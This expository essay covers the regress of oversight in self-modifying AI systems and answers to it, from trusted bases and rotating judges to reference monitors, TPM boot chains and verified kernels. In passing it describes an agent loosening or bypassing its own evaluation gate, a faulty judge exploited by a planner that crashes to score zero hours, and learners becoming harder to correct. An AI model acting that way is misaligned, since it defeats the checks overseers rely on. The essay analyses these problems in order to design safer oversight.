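# The regress of oversight in self-modifying AI, and the trusted base as an answer to it

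## The question and the terms it needs

A self-modifying reasoner is a computer system that can change its own reasoning procedures, as well as its beliefs and actions. Some changes could damage its reasoning, so it needs a procedure for evaluating proposed changes before it adopts them. If the system can change that procedure too, something must evaluate that change, and the system may be able to change that evaluator as well. This problem is called the regress of oversight. The most common answer is to stop at a small trusted base, a part that the system cannot alter and that must be correct for any guarantee about the system to hold.

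### A planner, a proposer and a judge

Suppose a delivery firm runs a program with three parts. The planner chooses actions, which here means assigning vans to routes each morning based on the day's orders. The proposer suggests changes to the planner's code. The judge accepts or rejects each change. It runs the current planner and the changed one on orders from a hundred past days, and installs the changed one if its total driving time is lower. The proposer can be as complicated as the firm likes, even a large language model that nobody understands in detail, because a bad change does no harm if the judge rejects it.

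Working systems have much the same outline. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a closed loop in which a system proposes a change, evaluates it, keeps it if it succeeds, and lets the modified system take part in the next round. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) call the judge's place in such a loop the meta-decision layer, which governs the self-edits that an agent accepts. They list it as one of five components of a learner, along with what the learner can represent, its update rule, its memory and its reward.

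Assigning vans to routes is object-level reasoning, which means reasoning about the task. The proposer and the judge work at the meta-level, which means they reason about the object-level reasoning. A successor is either the system as it will be after a change or a new system that the old one builds. The judge has a criterion (less driving time over the hundred days) and machinery that applies it (the code that runs the planners, adds up the hours and compares the totals). Either can be faulty while the other is sound.

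Suppose the proposer suggests a change to the judge. The new judge would test planners on twenty past days instead of a hundred, and so would work five times as fast. Who decides whether to install it? The present judge is little help as it stands, because it compares planners by their driving times, and a judge has no driving times to compare. The firm could write a second judge to assess changes to the first, but the proposer might then suggest a change to the second. The firm could also let the new judge rule on its own installation, or forbid such changes altogether. Wang and his co-authors call this the "who guards the guardians?" problem. They argue that a gate the agent can loosen, bypass or delete whenever it is inconvenient is only "another object of optimization".

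Approving a poor judge is also a more serious mistake than approving a poor planner. The current judge can replace a poor planner next week, but a poor new judge would take over next week's judging.

### What changes, and where the system ends

"Self-modification" covers several different events. In *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, Koch (2026) divides what a system can modify into functional rules, which constrain how it works; modification mechanisms, which can transform those rules; and evaluation criteria, which select among the transformations. He writes a system's organisation at time t as O_t = (Φ_t, M_t, N_t), where Φ_t is the rules, M_t the mechanisms and N_t the criteria. In the simplest case, a mechanism takes the current rule, the criterion and the state of the world, and returns the next rule.

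| Koch's kind | In the delivery program | In the training of a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Functional rule | the planner's code | the weights |
| Modification mechanism | the proposer, and the code that tests and installs | the optimiser, which adjusts the weights |
| Evaluation criterion | less driving time over a hundred days | the loss function, which scores errors |

A change of state falls under none of Koch's three headings. When the planner learns that a bridge has closed and sends the vans another way, its beliefs and actions change, but it reasons as before. The judge falls under two of the headings, because its code belongs with the mechanisms and its standard is the criterion. Making the judge add up hours faster and removing hours from its standard are both "changes to the judge", but they raise different problems. Koch finds no uncontroversial case of an artificial system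 that revises its own evaluation criterion. When engineers reshape a reward function, either they make the change themselves or some further criterion stays fixed while they do it.

Whether a modification counts as *self*-modification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system is only the model, the network in the table does not modify itself, because an outside trainer alters its weights. If the system includes the optimiser, it does modify itself, because its own operation produces the change. If the system is a whole training pipeline, with software that searches for better architectures and decides when to retrain, it may modify its own mechanisms too. The machinery is the same in all three descriptions. Koch warns that a wider boundary changes the object of analysis and does not show that the original model has gained more power over itself. He asks anyone who attributes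 self-modification to a system to state which unit they mean and use it consistently across examples.

The choice matters for present systems because most of them don't change their language model's weights. They rewrite the scaffold, the surrounding code that gives the model prompts, tools and a way of working. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) counts this as "recursive self-design" if the scaffold materially changes how the system uses the underlying model. That seems right for the model and scaffold together, but it would be wrong for the model alone.

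What counts as unchangeable also depends on where the boundary is drawn. Suppose the delivery program cannot write to the judge's files, but the firm's engineers can, and they approve whatever edits the proposer e-mails to them. The program cannot change its judge on its own, but the system that includes both the program and the engineers changes it every week.

### Three regresses

Discussions of who judges the judge often conflate three questions: how long to deliberate, what standard to use in deciding whether to accept a new one, and why to believe the judge. Each leads to a regress, but the regresses have different causes, and a remedy for one may not resolve the others.

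The regress of cost arises because judging takes time. A test on a hundred past days might take an hour, while a test on ten days might take six minutes but lead to more mistakes. Deciding how long to test also takes time, and so does deciding how much time to give to that decision. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) gives the example of a drone that gravity keeps pulling down while it works out where to fly.

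Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) state the regress precisely in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. An agent with unlimited resources picks the policy π that maximises its utility U(π). An agent with limited resources might instead maximise U(π) − C(π), where C(π) is the cost of evaluating the policy. But if we define U′(π) as U(π) − C(π), the agent is again maximising a utility function as though evaluating it had no cost. To include that cost, the agent would have to maximise U′(π) − C′(π), and so on. Each level accounts for the costs of the levels below it but adds a cost of its own that it leaves out. Ortega and colleagues conclude that no agent can fully grasp its own resources for deliberation, though they allow that reasoning about reasoning is still useful in practice.

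They add that the problem at a meta-level is typically harder than the one beneath it. How much harder is open to argument. Lin shows that for Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step planning under chance, taking into account the resources that planning uses is at most polynomially harder than planning with an algorithm that ignores them. Lin still finds the optimal version impractical and uses approximations. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* gives hardness results for three such problems, and its list of future work ends with algorithms for "meta-metareasoning" to control the metareasoning, followed by "etc." Economists met the same regress when they tried to model people of limited rationality as choosing the best decision procedure, or the best procedure for choosing a procedure. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*,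 argued that the regress is harmless in this setting because continuing it past every finite level yields a model of how the agent perceives all its options, including every way of refining its perceptions. In that model, the agent takes the option that looks best.

A time limit is enough for the delivery firm. It can give the judge one hour per suggestion and accept that an hour is probably not ideal. The limit ends the deliberation with some loss of efficiency, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to believe the verdict.

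The regress of standards would remain even if judging took no time or resources. Suppose the present planner needs 400 hours of driving over the hundred test days and makes 30 late deliveries, while a rival needs 420 hours and makes 5. The present criterion counts only driving hours, so the rival loses. The proposer now suggests a new criterion, hours plus one for each late delivery, on which the rival wins by 425 to 430. Switching is a mistake by the old criterion, because it leads to 20 more hours of driving, but an improvement by the new one. Even a flawless judge could not settle whether the system should adopt the new criterion, because the answer depends on which criterion the judge applies.

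Koch calls this the evaluative lock. If the old criterion authorises the change, the new one rests on the old one's authority. If some further criterion authorises it, we have to say what that criterion is and how it relates to the old one. Koch thinks criteria can still change. Any definite judgement needs some standard that stays fixed while it is made, a condition he calls local evaluative closure, but the standard used in one episode can be judged in the next. The lock therefore rules out judging without any standard, but not a long series of revisions, each sound by the standard of its time, that ends in a standard the first would have rejected.

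A criterion may need to change for ordinary reasons. According to the survey of self-improving systems, the best current agent is not necessarily the one most able to produce stronger descendants, so a test of present performance may measure the wrong thing. Wang and his co-authors similarly claim that a learner can keep its visible competence while becoming harder to correct. Their evidence so far is slight. In a small synthetic experiment, they trained one classifier to a fixed budget and another to more than twice that budget. Accuracy on familiar data was 0.917 for the first and 0.915 for the second. After the same corrective training, the first gained 0.0050 in accuracy and the second 0.0044, a difference several times smaller than the spread they report around either figure. The experiment shows what a criterion of future correctability might measure, but it provides little evidence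 about how often such losses happen.

The regress of trust is about whether the machinery that does the judging works correctly. Suppose everyone agrees that driving time is the right criterion, and the judge reports that a new planner saves 20 hours. The firm can't verify that report from the judge's log, because the log consists of the judge's own measurements. It lists three hundred accepted changes and records every one as cutting the driving time, but a judge that measured badly would have produced an equally good log.

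Philosophers call this pattern epistemic circularity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* gives Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who wants to know whether her fuel gauge is reliable. She sees that the gauge reads full, concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the two agree. After many such agreements she infers that the gauge is accurate, though she has never looked in the tank. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid compared such proofs to asking a man whether he is honest. William Alston, who gave epistemic circularity its name, was more lenient. He argued that if a source is in fact reliable, beliefs drawn from it can be justified, and so can an argument from those beliefs to its reliability. But he conceded that one can say the same of crystal-ball gazing. The log therefore doesn't help someone who does not yet know whether the judge works.

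Fuel receipts would be better evidence because they come from outside the judge. But someone must then check the receipts, perhaps against a third source, and the supply of sources is finite. A trusted base can end this regress by giving people one small part to check thoroughly and then rely on. It does not address the regress of standards, because even a base that applied "less driving time" without error would not settle whether the firm should want less driving time.

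### Trusted base and fixed core

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee about the system to hold. The fixed core is the part that the system itself cannot change. A part can belong to either without belonging to the other. People tend to use the two terms interchangeably, perhaps because the trusted base and the fixed core would coincide in a good design.

Suppose the firm burns the judge's code into read-only memory, and the code wrongly records zero hours of driving for any test day on which a planner crashes. Sooner or later the proposer suggests a planner that crashes on all hundred days. Its total is zero hours, the best possible score, so the judge installs it, and the next morning no van leaves the depot. The judge was wrong even though it was in the fixed core throughout, and the system cannot repair it because the protection against bad changes to the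 judge also blocks good ones.

The compiler, the program that translates the judge's source code into the instructions the machine runs, is an example of a part that is relied on but changeable. Suppose the firm locks the source but not the memory, and leaves the compiler among the ordinary software that the proposer may update. The guarantee that only better planners get installed depends on the compiler as much as on the judge, because a bad compiler can turn a correct judge into a faulty one. Reading the source would not reveal the fault. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes a compiler that plants a hidden flaw in the programs it translates and makes every later version of itself do the same, with no trace in any source file. The compiler is therefore in the trusted base whether or not the firm intended this. Some AI systems include a part that is both relied on and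 changeable by design. Hyperagents, one of the systems in the survey, pairs an agent that does tasks with a meta-agent responsible for improving it, and the meta-agent is itself editable.

A designer who wants to end the regress of trust at a fixed core therefore has to show that everything the guarantee depends on is inside the core and is correct. Locking the compiler would have dealt with one fault, but finding the other would have required checking how the judge counts a crash.

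## The regress argument and the possible answers

The regress argument has three premises.

1. Every procedure that governs reasoning can go wrong, so it needs a controller, meaning a procedure that can check it and reject or correct what it does.
2. A controller is itself a procedure that governs reasoning.
3. No procedure controls itself, whether directly or by way of other procedures.

In the delivery program, the judge controls the planner. Like the planner, the judge governs reasoning, so it also needs a controller. The judge can't control itself, and the planner can't control the judge, because the planner would then indirectly control itself. A new procedure has to control the judge, and that procedure needs another new one to control it. The chain continues forever without returning to an earlier procedure. A real machine has only finitely many procedures, so no machine can give every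 procedure the controller that the premises require.

Without the words "by way of other procedures," two judges could control each other, and the chain would loop back after two steps.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member but no last, in which each member leads to the next. A regress can count against a theory either because its endlessness is objectionable or because it reveals some other fault. If every judge takes an hour, the endlessness is objectionable because no planner ever gets installed. Even if judges take no time, the regress reveals that nobody has been given a reason to believe any of them.

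The argument has four possible answers. One is to stop at a trusted base, which means denying that every procedure needs a controller. For example, the firm might prove its judge correct before switching it on and then let it run unsupervised. The people who write the proof can make mistakes, so this answer works only if their check is good enough, though it need not be infallible.

One answer is to reject the third premise and let a procedure control itself. The firm could give its judge a criterion for judges as well as one for planners, and let the judge rule on proposals to change its own code. No further level would then be needed, but if the judge has a fault, that fault may also affect its rulings on its own code.

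One can also accept all three premises but deny that an endless chain does any harm. This works if the higher levels matter less and less, so that the whole chain adds up to something finite, or if the verdict stops changing at some level. The machine then only has to run a finite procedure in place of the chain.

The remaining answer is to have an engineer choose the procedure that acts as judge. The engineer controls the judge but isn't one of the program's procedures, so the second premise is false for the program. It is still true for the firm, whose engineers also reason and make mistakes.

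### Whether anything has to stay fixed for good

*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) cites an observation by Steunebrink and Schmidhuber about the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove the rewrite worthwhile. They observed that anyone who builds one must either accept an endless loop of evaluators or declare one evaluator fixed. People often draw a stronger conclusion from the regress, namely that this evaluator must stay fixed permanently, so a self-modifying reasoner must contain a part that never changes.

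"At every change, something stands still" does not imply "something stands still through every change." The first claim allows a different part of the system to stand still at each change, while the second requires the same part to stand still throughout. The invalid inference is from ∀c ∃x to ∃x ∀c, where c ranges over changes and x over parts of the system.

Suppose the firm runs two judges, A and B. On Mondays it locks A, and A rules on changes to B. On Thursdays it locks B, and B rules on changes to A. A locked judge therefore rules on every change to the other judge. After a year the firm may have replaced both judges many times, possibly leaving none of the original code in either.

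Koch's principle of local evaluative closure has the same limited scope, since it requires a standard to stay fixed only during a single judgement. He thinks the freedom to change the standard afterwards has drawbacks. Any definite guarantee about a self-modification holds only relative to the context that was stable when someone made the judgement. And if the system can revise its mechanisms and criteria as well as its rules, it is no longer clear what makes the later system the same as the earlier one.

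If the program can't change the code that locks A on Mondays and B on Thursdays, then the timetable is a fixed core. Most real designs probably contain something of the kind, if only the hardware, but a design doesn't have to include one. The firm could let the two judges change the timetable by agreement, and could let them change the rule about agreement too, though this may not be wise.

One practical reason to prefer a permanent core is that each replacement can introduce a fault. Suppose each replacement independently has a 1% chance of bringing in a faulty judge, and nobody ever repairs a faulty one. After sixty-nine replacements, the chance that at least one fault has entered is about 50% (1 − 0.99^69 ≈ 0.5). If the firm had permanently locked in a judge with a 1% chance of being faulty, the chance of a fault would still be 1%. But rotation also gives the firm chances to repair a fault,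 which a permanent lock does not, so the comparison depends on how often the judges catch each other's mistakes.

Perrier expresses mathematically the idea that something must stay fixed. In this account, modification is one thing acting on another, and it needs a "supplement", Jacques Derrida's word for a structure outside the present operation that makes the operation possible. The part that does the modifying must stay unmodified "at least for the duration of change". So far this agrees with Koch, and both accounts allow a different part to stay fixed during the next change.

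The mathematics treats the possible states of a system as vectors, and treats an update U as an operator that turns present states into later ones. A second operator, Π, picks out the states that have some property regarded as essential to the system. It leaves a state with the property as it is, and sends a state without it to zero. The update preserves the property if

UΠ = ΠU, which is the same as [U, Π] = UΠ − ΠU = 0.

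In words, the two operations commute, meaning that picking out and then updating gives the same result as updating and then picking out. Suppose the property is that the judge counts a crash as a failure. An update that rewrites only the planner commutes with Π, because the judge counts crashes the same way before and after. An update that replaces such a judge with one that records a crash as zero hours of driving does not commute with Π, so it does not preserve the property. If we pick out first, the original system passes, and the update then gives it the bad judge. If we update first, the system fails and we get zero.

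The condition requires a property of the judge to stay the same through every change, but not any particular component. Engineers could rewrite every line of the judge and still satisfy the condition, as long as each version counted a crash as a failure. A system that satisfies it may therefore contain no part that anyone could lock.

The condition also rules out repairs. Suppose an update turns a system's bad judge into a good one. If we pick out systems with good judges before updating, we get zero, and updating zero gives zero. If we update first, the system has a good judge and is picked out, so the results again differ. A system whose updates all satisfy the condition can therefore never lose or acquire the property. The judge in read-only memory that scored crashes as zero hours could not be repaired either.

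Perrier's main result concerns systems that can alter the tests by which they recognise their own features. Let D stand for those tests, R for the operator that produces the system's model of itself, and U for an update to the system. If R is built from sums and products of D and operators that commute with U, then [U, R] is a sum of terms that each contain [U, D]. For example, if R = D², then [U, D²] = [U, D]D + D[U, D]. An update that disturbs the tests will therefore usually disturb the self-model too, although the terms can cancel. When the self-model is disturbed, the description the system produces after the update differs from the result of applying the update to its old description. Perrier concludes that such a system has an identity only relative to what an observer chooses to treat as fixed.

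This relies on strong assumptions. Updates must be linear operators, the self-model must be an algebraic combination of the tests, and the update must act on those tests. Perrier excludes systems that identify their features in other ways, such as by pointers that, roughly like serial numbers, refer by outside convention. Even under these assumptions, the algebra allows a property to survive both U and D, but requires that Π also commute with [U, D].

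The algebra also does not prove that modification needs something outside it. Perrier defines a supplement as anything that commutes with the update, and every operator commutes with itself, so by this definition each update is its own supplement. Perrier assumes that an outside part is needed. This is reasonable for any single change, but it does not support the idea of a core that lasts through all of them.

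### When the cost of deliberation converges

In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) counts the regress problem among the best-known paradoxes in the study of reasoners with limited resources. Gilbert Ryle used a regress of this kind in 1949 against the view that an action is intelligent only if intelligent planning precedes it. That planning would itself need earlier intelligent planning, and so on without end, which Ryle took to show that the view is absurd.

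Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that an endless chain is not in itself absurd. Game theorists often assume that the rules of a game are common knowledge, meaning that each player knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. This endless chain does no harm, because they can also define common knowledge without mentioning infinity. Mongin proposes to call a regress of decisions harmless if it converges, by which he means that the decision stays the same from some level onwards.

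The time that a regress takes can converge too. Suppose a decision takes 100 seconds, and each level of reasoning above it takes a tenth as long as the level below. Deciding how to decide takes 10 seconds, deciding how to do that takes 1 second, the next level takes 0.1 seconds, and so on. All the higher levels together add

10 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + … = 100/9, or about 11 seconds.

No computer can carry out infinitely many steps, but it doesn't need to. The eleventh level above the decision would get a billionth of a second, so a program could stop there without losing anything useful.

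The result depends on how long each level takes compared with the one below. If each took nine tenths as long, the higher levels would add 900 seconds. If each took just as long, the total would grow without limit. Ortega and colleagues hold that problems at a meta-level are typically harder than those beneath them. If so, higher levels won't take less time on their own, and the designer has to make them faster by using cruder methods.

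A finite total does not guarantee that the levels agree on what to do. Mongin shows this with a simple model, adapted from earlier joint work, in which a firm sets its output according to the wage rate. Suppose the best output is 10 units when wages are low and 6 when they are high. A rule that covers both cases costs 2 to run, while a rule that always gives the same answer costs 1. Once the firm counts these costs, the rule that covers both cases is never the best choice, because "always 10" gives the same output for less when wages are low, and "always 6" does when they are high.

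But "use 'always 10' at low wages and 'always 6' at high wages" is itself a rule for both cases, one level up, and it costs something to run. When the firm counts that cost, the same reasoning leads it to replace the new rule with a cheaper one, and then to replace the rule that chose the cheaper one. Mongin shows more generally that if a rule with more distinct decisions always costs more, then either the best first-level rule gives the same decision in every circumstance, or the regress doesn't converge in any circumstance.

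In this example the firm still makes 10 units at low wages, whichever level it reasons from, but its procedure for arriving at 10 never settles. That is a milder problem than an output that keeps changing, although Mongin notes that counting the cost of a decision can change the decision. The result also depends on the wage affecting costs at every level, as it does if the firm pays its programmers the same wage. Mongin says the regress would change character completely without this feature, and he claims only an argument against optimisation, not an impossibility theorem.

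In his model, the firm can also escape the regress by optimising up to some chosen level and, above that, adopting a constant rule that endorses the level below. The decision then stops changing, because the firm has stopped optimising. Mongin admits that such a routine may be grossly inefficient. The firm is in effect stopping at a base that it chose because it is cheap, without claiming that it is correct.

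Lipman's result is more favourable to the endless chain, but it concerns the menu of options rather than the choice from it. Suppose someone can take either $100 or a payment that is $200 if a given 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The number is written down in front of them, so they have all the information they need, but they don't know what it implies.

The menu starts with two items, the $100 and the gamble. We should add ways of finding out more, such as running a primality test. The person may be unsure how long the test would take, so we should also add ways of finding that out, such as buying a book of algorithms. They may be unsure about the book as well. Lipman looks for a fixed point of this process, a menu that already contains every available way of resolving uncertainty about its own items.

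Adding levels one, two, three and so on generally doesn't produce a menu that stops growing. For example, a procedure might run a computation from level one, then one that first becomes available at level two, then one from level three, and so on without end. Because it draws on every finite level, it belongs to none of them. Including it requires a further level after all the finite ones, which brings new uncertainty and new options. Lipman proves that if the construction continues far enough past the finite levels, it always reaches a menu that no longer grows.

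The finite levels are enough under tighter conditions, namely that each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many aspects of the person's uncertainty, and that the number of steps is limited. A real computer working to a deadline seems to meet these conditions.

Lipman's theorem offers limited help to a self-modifying reasoner. The economist who builds the model, rather than the agent in it, works through the levels of the regress. The proof shows that a final menu exists but does not provide a way to construct it. Lipman allows that the agent's view of which option is best may be seriously flawed, and he remarks that no procedure on the menu can resolve the uncertainty about itself. So even a complete menu of judges would contain no judge that could settle every doubt about its own reliability.

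A designer can avoid the levels altogether. Let M be a machine, E the range of situations it will meet, and V(p) the average utility that results when M runs program p in those situations. The designer picks the program with the highest V(p) among those M can run. AI researchers call such a program bounded-optimal. Time the program spends deliberating, including deliberating about deliberation, delays its actions and so already lowers V(p), which means the designer doesn't have to subtract anything more for it. The program also doesn't have to prove that it is optimal to achieve the highest average utility.

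Suppose the firm's designer simulates a year of deliveries with each of three judges. The first tests every new planner on a hundred past days and saves 500 hours of driving. The second tests on ten days and saves 400 hours. The third tests on ten days, continues to a hundred if the result is close, and saves 550 hours. If these are all the programs the machine can run, the third is bounded-optimal. It decides how long to test each planner, but no part of it decides whether its stopping rule is the best one, since the designer did that beforehand.

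The designer's own search takes time, so the designer faces the same question of how much to deliberate. But a designer who spends 1,000 hours choosing a program that will make a million decisions has spent only 3.6 seconds per decision, which is a good reason to do the hard thinking in advance.

Changing situations cause a problem because V(p) depends on the E that the designer assumed. A judge chosen for vans may do badly when the firm switches to bicycles. If the system must then choose a better program for itself, it takes on the designer's job and the computation it requires. This is the normal case for a self-modifying reasoner. Bounded optimality explains how a program can deliberate sensibly without an infinite regress, but it gives the program no way to judge a replacement.

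### Why trust does not converge in the same way

Someone can decide to spend less time on the higher levels of deliberation, but placing a judge higher up doesn't make it more reliable. Suppose the firm's top judge wrongly accepts 1% of the bad changes put to it. If the firm inserts more judges beneath it until there are ten in all, they may catch more bad planners, but the top judge will still accept 1% of the bad changes to the judge directly under it.

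Adding a new judge above the old one doesn't help much either, because the firm then depends on the new judge's error rate, which nobody has measured. Even if each judge in a chain erred a tenth as often as the one below, so that the rates ran 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on towards zero, someone would have to establish those rates with evidence from a source they already had reason to trust.

Judges work better when they check the same change in parallel. If two judges each accept 1% of bad changes, their errors are independent, and the firm installs a change only when both accept it, one bad change in ten thousand gets through. But independence is hard to secure. Suppose both judges depend on the same compiler, and a flaw in it makes them accept the same 0.5% of bad changes. Adding a hundred more judges built with that compiler would not bring the rate below 0.5%. The compiler and the code that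 combines the verdicts are in the trusted base however many judges there are.

There is also reason to suspect that the top level will be worse than the levels beneath it. A reasoner with limited resources tests some of its procedures against alternatives and leaves others alone. The tested procedures are its interior, and the outermost untested ones are its boundary. The delivery firm might review its routes every day, its planner every week and its judge once a year. The annual review follows a form that the founder wrote in an afternoon and nobody has looked at since. The justification for a van's route, like every other justification in the firm, leads through the planner, the judge and the annual review to that form, which has had the least scrutiny.

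Reviewing the form would not change the pattern, because the method of reviewing it would become the new boundary. Each level further out has more to cover and less time to cover it. The total time in the earlier series converges to 11 seconds only because the higher levels get almost no time, and a procedure reviewed for a billionth of a second has barely been examined.

Some decisions seem to be justified by their results, without any appeal to the boundary, but the firm learns those results only afterwards. If it spends ten hours finding a faster routing method that saves an hour a day, it recovers the time in ten days. When it decided to search, however, it relied on some rule of thumb about when research is worthwhile, and it may never have compared that rule with another. People who tune machine-learning systems face the same question and usually stop after a level or two, because they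 expect smaller gains from each further level. Their experience supports this expectation but doesn't prove that it will hold for the next problem.

A more helpful reply is to distinguish two kinds of thing within the boundary, floors and ceilings. Floors are foundations, such as the axioms a system reasons from or its basic model of the world. Ceilings are quick heuristics that the system applies without first thinking about whether to apply them. In AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, the floor is the model of the game that lets the program search through future moves, and the ceiling is the pair of neural networks that suggest moves and evaluate positions. The search keeps producing evidence about how good the networks' suggestions were, so the networks can improve in small, frequent steps. A poor suggestion wastes some search, but a mistake in the rules of the game would corrupt the whole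 search and everything the networks learn from it.

The distinction is not always this clear. One could equally call the fixed rule that adjusts AlphaGo's networks the program's ceiling, since nothing in the program stands above it, and call the networks the floor. But the risks differ. A heuristic for choosing which proposals to test first may not need much scrutiny, because its results will show whether it works. The judge's criterion and the logic in which the judge checks proofs need more, because errors there affect the evidence by which anyone would notice them. Improving heuristics is also limited mainly by computing time, whereas a system that examines its own foundations runs into the problems of self-reference that Gödel's theorem made famous.

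The argument about the boundary also assumes that the reasoner has to do all the examining itself. Engineers can examine the outermost procedure before the system starts, and give it more attention than anything else in the system. The procedure has to be small enough for people to check thoroughly. Locking the founder's form without examining it this way would only protect the least examined procedure in the firm.

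## Trusted computing bases and verified kernels

Computer security also has a regress of trust. A program that protects the files on a shared computer can contain a fault, and so can a second program that monitors the first. Since the 1970s, security engineers have ended this regress by choosing a small part of the machine and checking it as thoroughly as they can.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It could keep outsiders away from its machines, but it had little defence against malicious users with legitimate accounts, who could write programs to attack the operating system from inside. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a specialist panel's advice to put a "reference monitor" between users' programs and everything those programs might try to access.

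The monitor works from a table. Each row stands for a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column for an object, such as a file, a device or another program. The cell where they meet lists what the subject may do to the object, for example read it, change it or run it. When a program tries to open a file, the monitor looks up the cell and allows or refuses the attempt. The hardware and software that do this in a real machine have to meet three requirements:

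1. Nobody can tamper with them.
2. They check every access, without exception.
3. They are small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The first requirement is needed because a user who can alter the monitor can make it approve anything. The second is strict because any program that engineers exempt from the checks can reach anything, so it becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself be tamper-proof and small. The third is needed because the whole system's security depends on the monitor, so nobody has grounds to certify the system without establishing that the monitor works in all cases.

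Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system that ran on a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for basic tasks such as input and output, and the hardware suspended its checks while most of the operating system ran, so it did not meet the second requirement. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Several teams had also broken into it, so it did not meet the first requirement.

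Those break-ins came from "tiger teams", groups that organisations asked to attack their systems. Anderson thought the attacks were of limited use as evidence because they could only show that a system was insecure. If a team failed, a more skilled team might still have succeeded. At the time, no known tiger team had failed. The panel wanted engineers to write a precise model of a secure system, prove that the model was secure, and then demonstrate that the real system matched it.

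Even a perfect monitor would depend on things outside it. The panel assumed that the system identified its users correctly, that guards and locks protected the equipment, and that the hardware worked properly. It thought hardware faults had little effect on security, apart from a few isolated incidents.

### From the monitor to the trusted computing base

The US Department of Defense built on this work in the Orange Book, its criteria for rating secure computers. It defines the trusted computing base as all of a system's protection mechanisms, including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. This base doesn't have to be small, and in an older system with security features added later, it might include most of the operating system. The criteria allowed such systems but rated them lower, because evaluators could only test them, and no test of something so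 complex can be exhaustive.

The Orange Book also notes that enforcement depends on what administrators enter. If an administrator gives a clerk a general's clearance by mistake, even a flawless base will let the clerk read the general's files.

A later definition specifies that the base is small. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, describe it as a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. They were designing a system in which a computer had to decide whether to grant requests from other computers, and they found a way to keep most of the work out of the base.

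Suppose a user asks a distant server for a file. Granting the request requires evidence that the message came from the user, that the user belongs to a certain group, and that the group may read the file. Finding this evidence may mean searching several databases and contacting servers around the world. Untrusted software can do this, because the evidence consists of digitally signed statements, which nobody can forge without the signer's key. A very simple algorithm then checks that the statements together justify the request. Only that algorithm, the encryption and the keys have to be in the trusted base.

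The delivery firm's proposer and judge divide the work in the same way. This division helps only when checking is much easier than finding, as it is with signatures.

Lampson and colleagues note that untrusted parts can still do harm by failing to deliver evidence, which causes the server to refuse a request it should have granted. They call a system "fail-secure" if untrusted parts can cause only this kind of mistake. Such a system protects files from unauthorized readers but doesn't guarantee access for authorized ones.

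### A boot chain and its root

A monitor can't protect anything until it is running, and an attacker might replace it before the computer starts. Many computers guard against this by having each piece of software examine the next one as the computer boots. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, specifies a version that relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), usually a separate chip with memory that the rest of the computer can't write to directly.

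1. When the computer resets, its processor starts running a fixed set of first instructions.
2. Those instructions compute a hash of the operating system's loader. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice any change to the file changes it. The instructions send the hash to the TPM and then hand control to the loader.
3. The loader computes a hash of the operating system, sends it to the TPM and hands over control.
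4. The operating system does the same for the applications.

The order within each step matters, because a corrupt loader could lie about its own hash if it were already running. The TPM also combines the hashes in a way that prevents later software from erasing them. When it receives a measurement m, it replaces the value r in its register with

r′ = H(r ‖ m),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one value follows the other. If an attacker substitutes a corrupt loader, the first instructions send the TPM the wrong hash before the loader runs. The loader can then send any values it likes. To bring the register back to the value for an honest boot, though, it would have to find an m that produces exactly that result, and nobody knows a practical way to do this with a good hash function.

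In this version, the corrupt loader still runs. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007) allows a machine to enter an insecure state but not to report falsely on whether it has done so. The TPM signs the contents of its register, and another computer can inspect them and refuse to interact with the machine. Other designs, such as the "trusted boot" described in the Trusted Computing Group's *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?*, stop the boot when a check fails. Both approaches need a list of acceptable hashes or of companies whose signatures are accepted. A hash identifies software but doesn't show that it is any good, and even a reputable company may unknowingly sign flawed code.

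Nothing earlier in the chain can examine the first instructions. They are one of three "roots of trust" in these specifications, along with the part that stores the measurements and the part that reports them. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) defines roots of trust as parts that "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". The 2007 overview said only that misbehaviour "might not be detected". The glossary entry *roots of trust* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) concludes that such parts have to be secure by design.

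The Trusted Computing Group bases trust in a root on how its makers built it, because nobody can determine whether the root is behaving properly. Independent experts can evaluate the design of a TPM, and a certificate can identify its maker and the level of evaluation it passed. The computer's maker can issue another certificate to show that the TPM is properly installed. The regress therefore continues outside the machine, where people and institutions have to decide which experts and manufacturers to believe.

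A root of trust can also change. The TPM specification provides for upgrades in the field, so the chip's maker can change the code that everything else relies on. This allows repairs, but it also adds the upgrade procedure to the trusted base.

### What the seL4 proof covers

An operating system's kernel runs with full control of the hardware. Ordinary kernels often have millions of lines of code, and a fault anywhere in one can defeat every protection built on it. A microkernel keeps only the most basic functions, such as dividing up memory and passing messages, and leaves the rest to programs with fewer privileges. seL4 is a microkernel that researchers in Australia designed to be proved correct. Klein and colleagues reported the proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), thirty-seven years after the Anderson panel asked for something like it.

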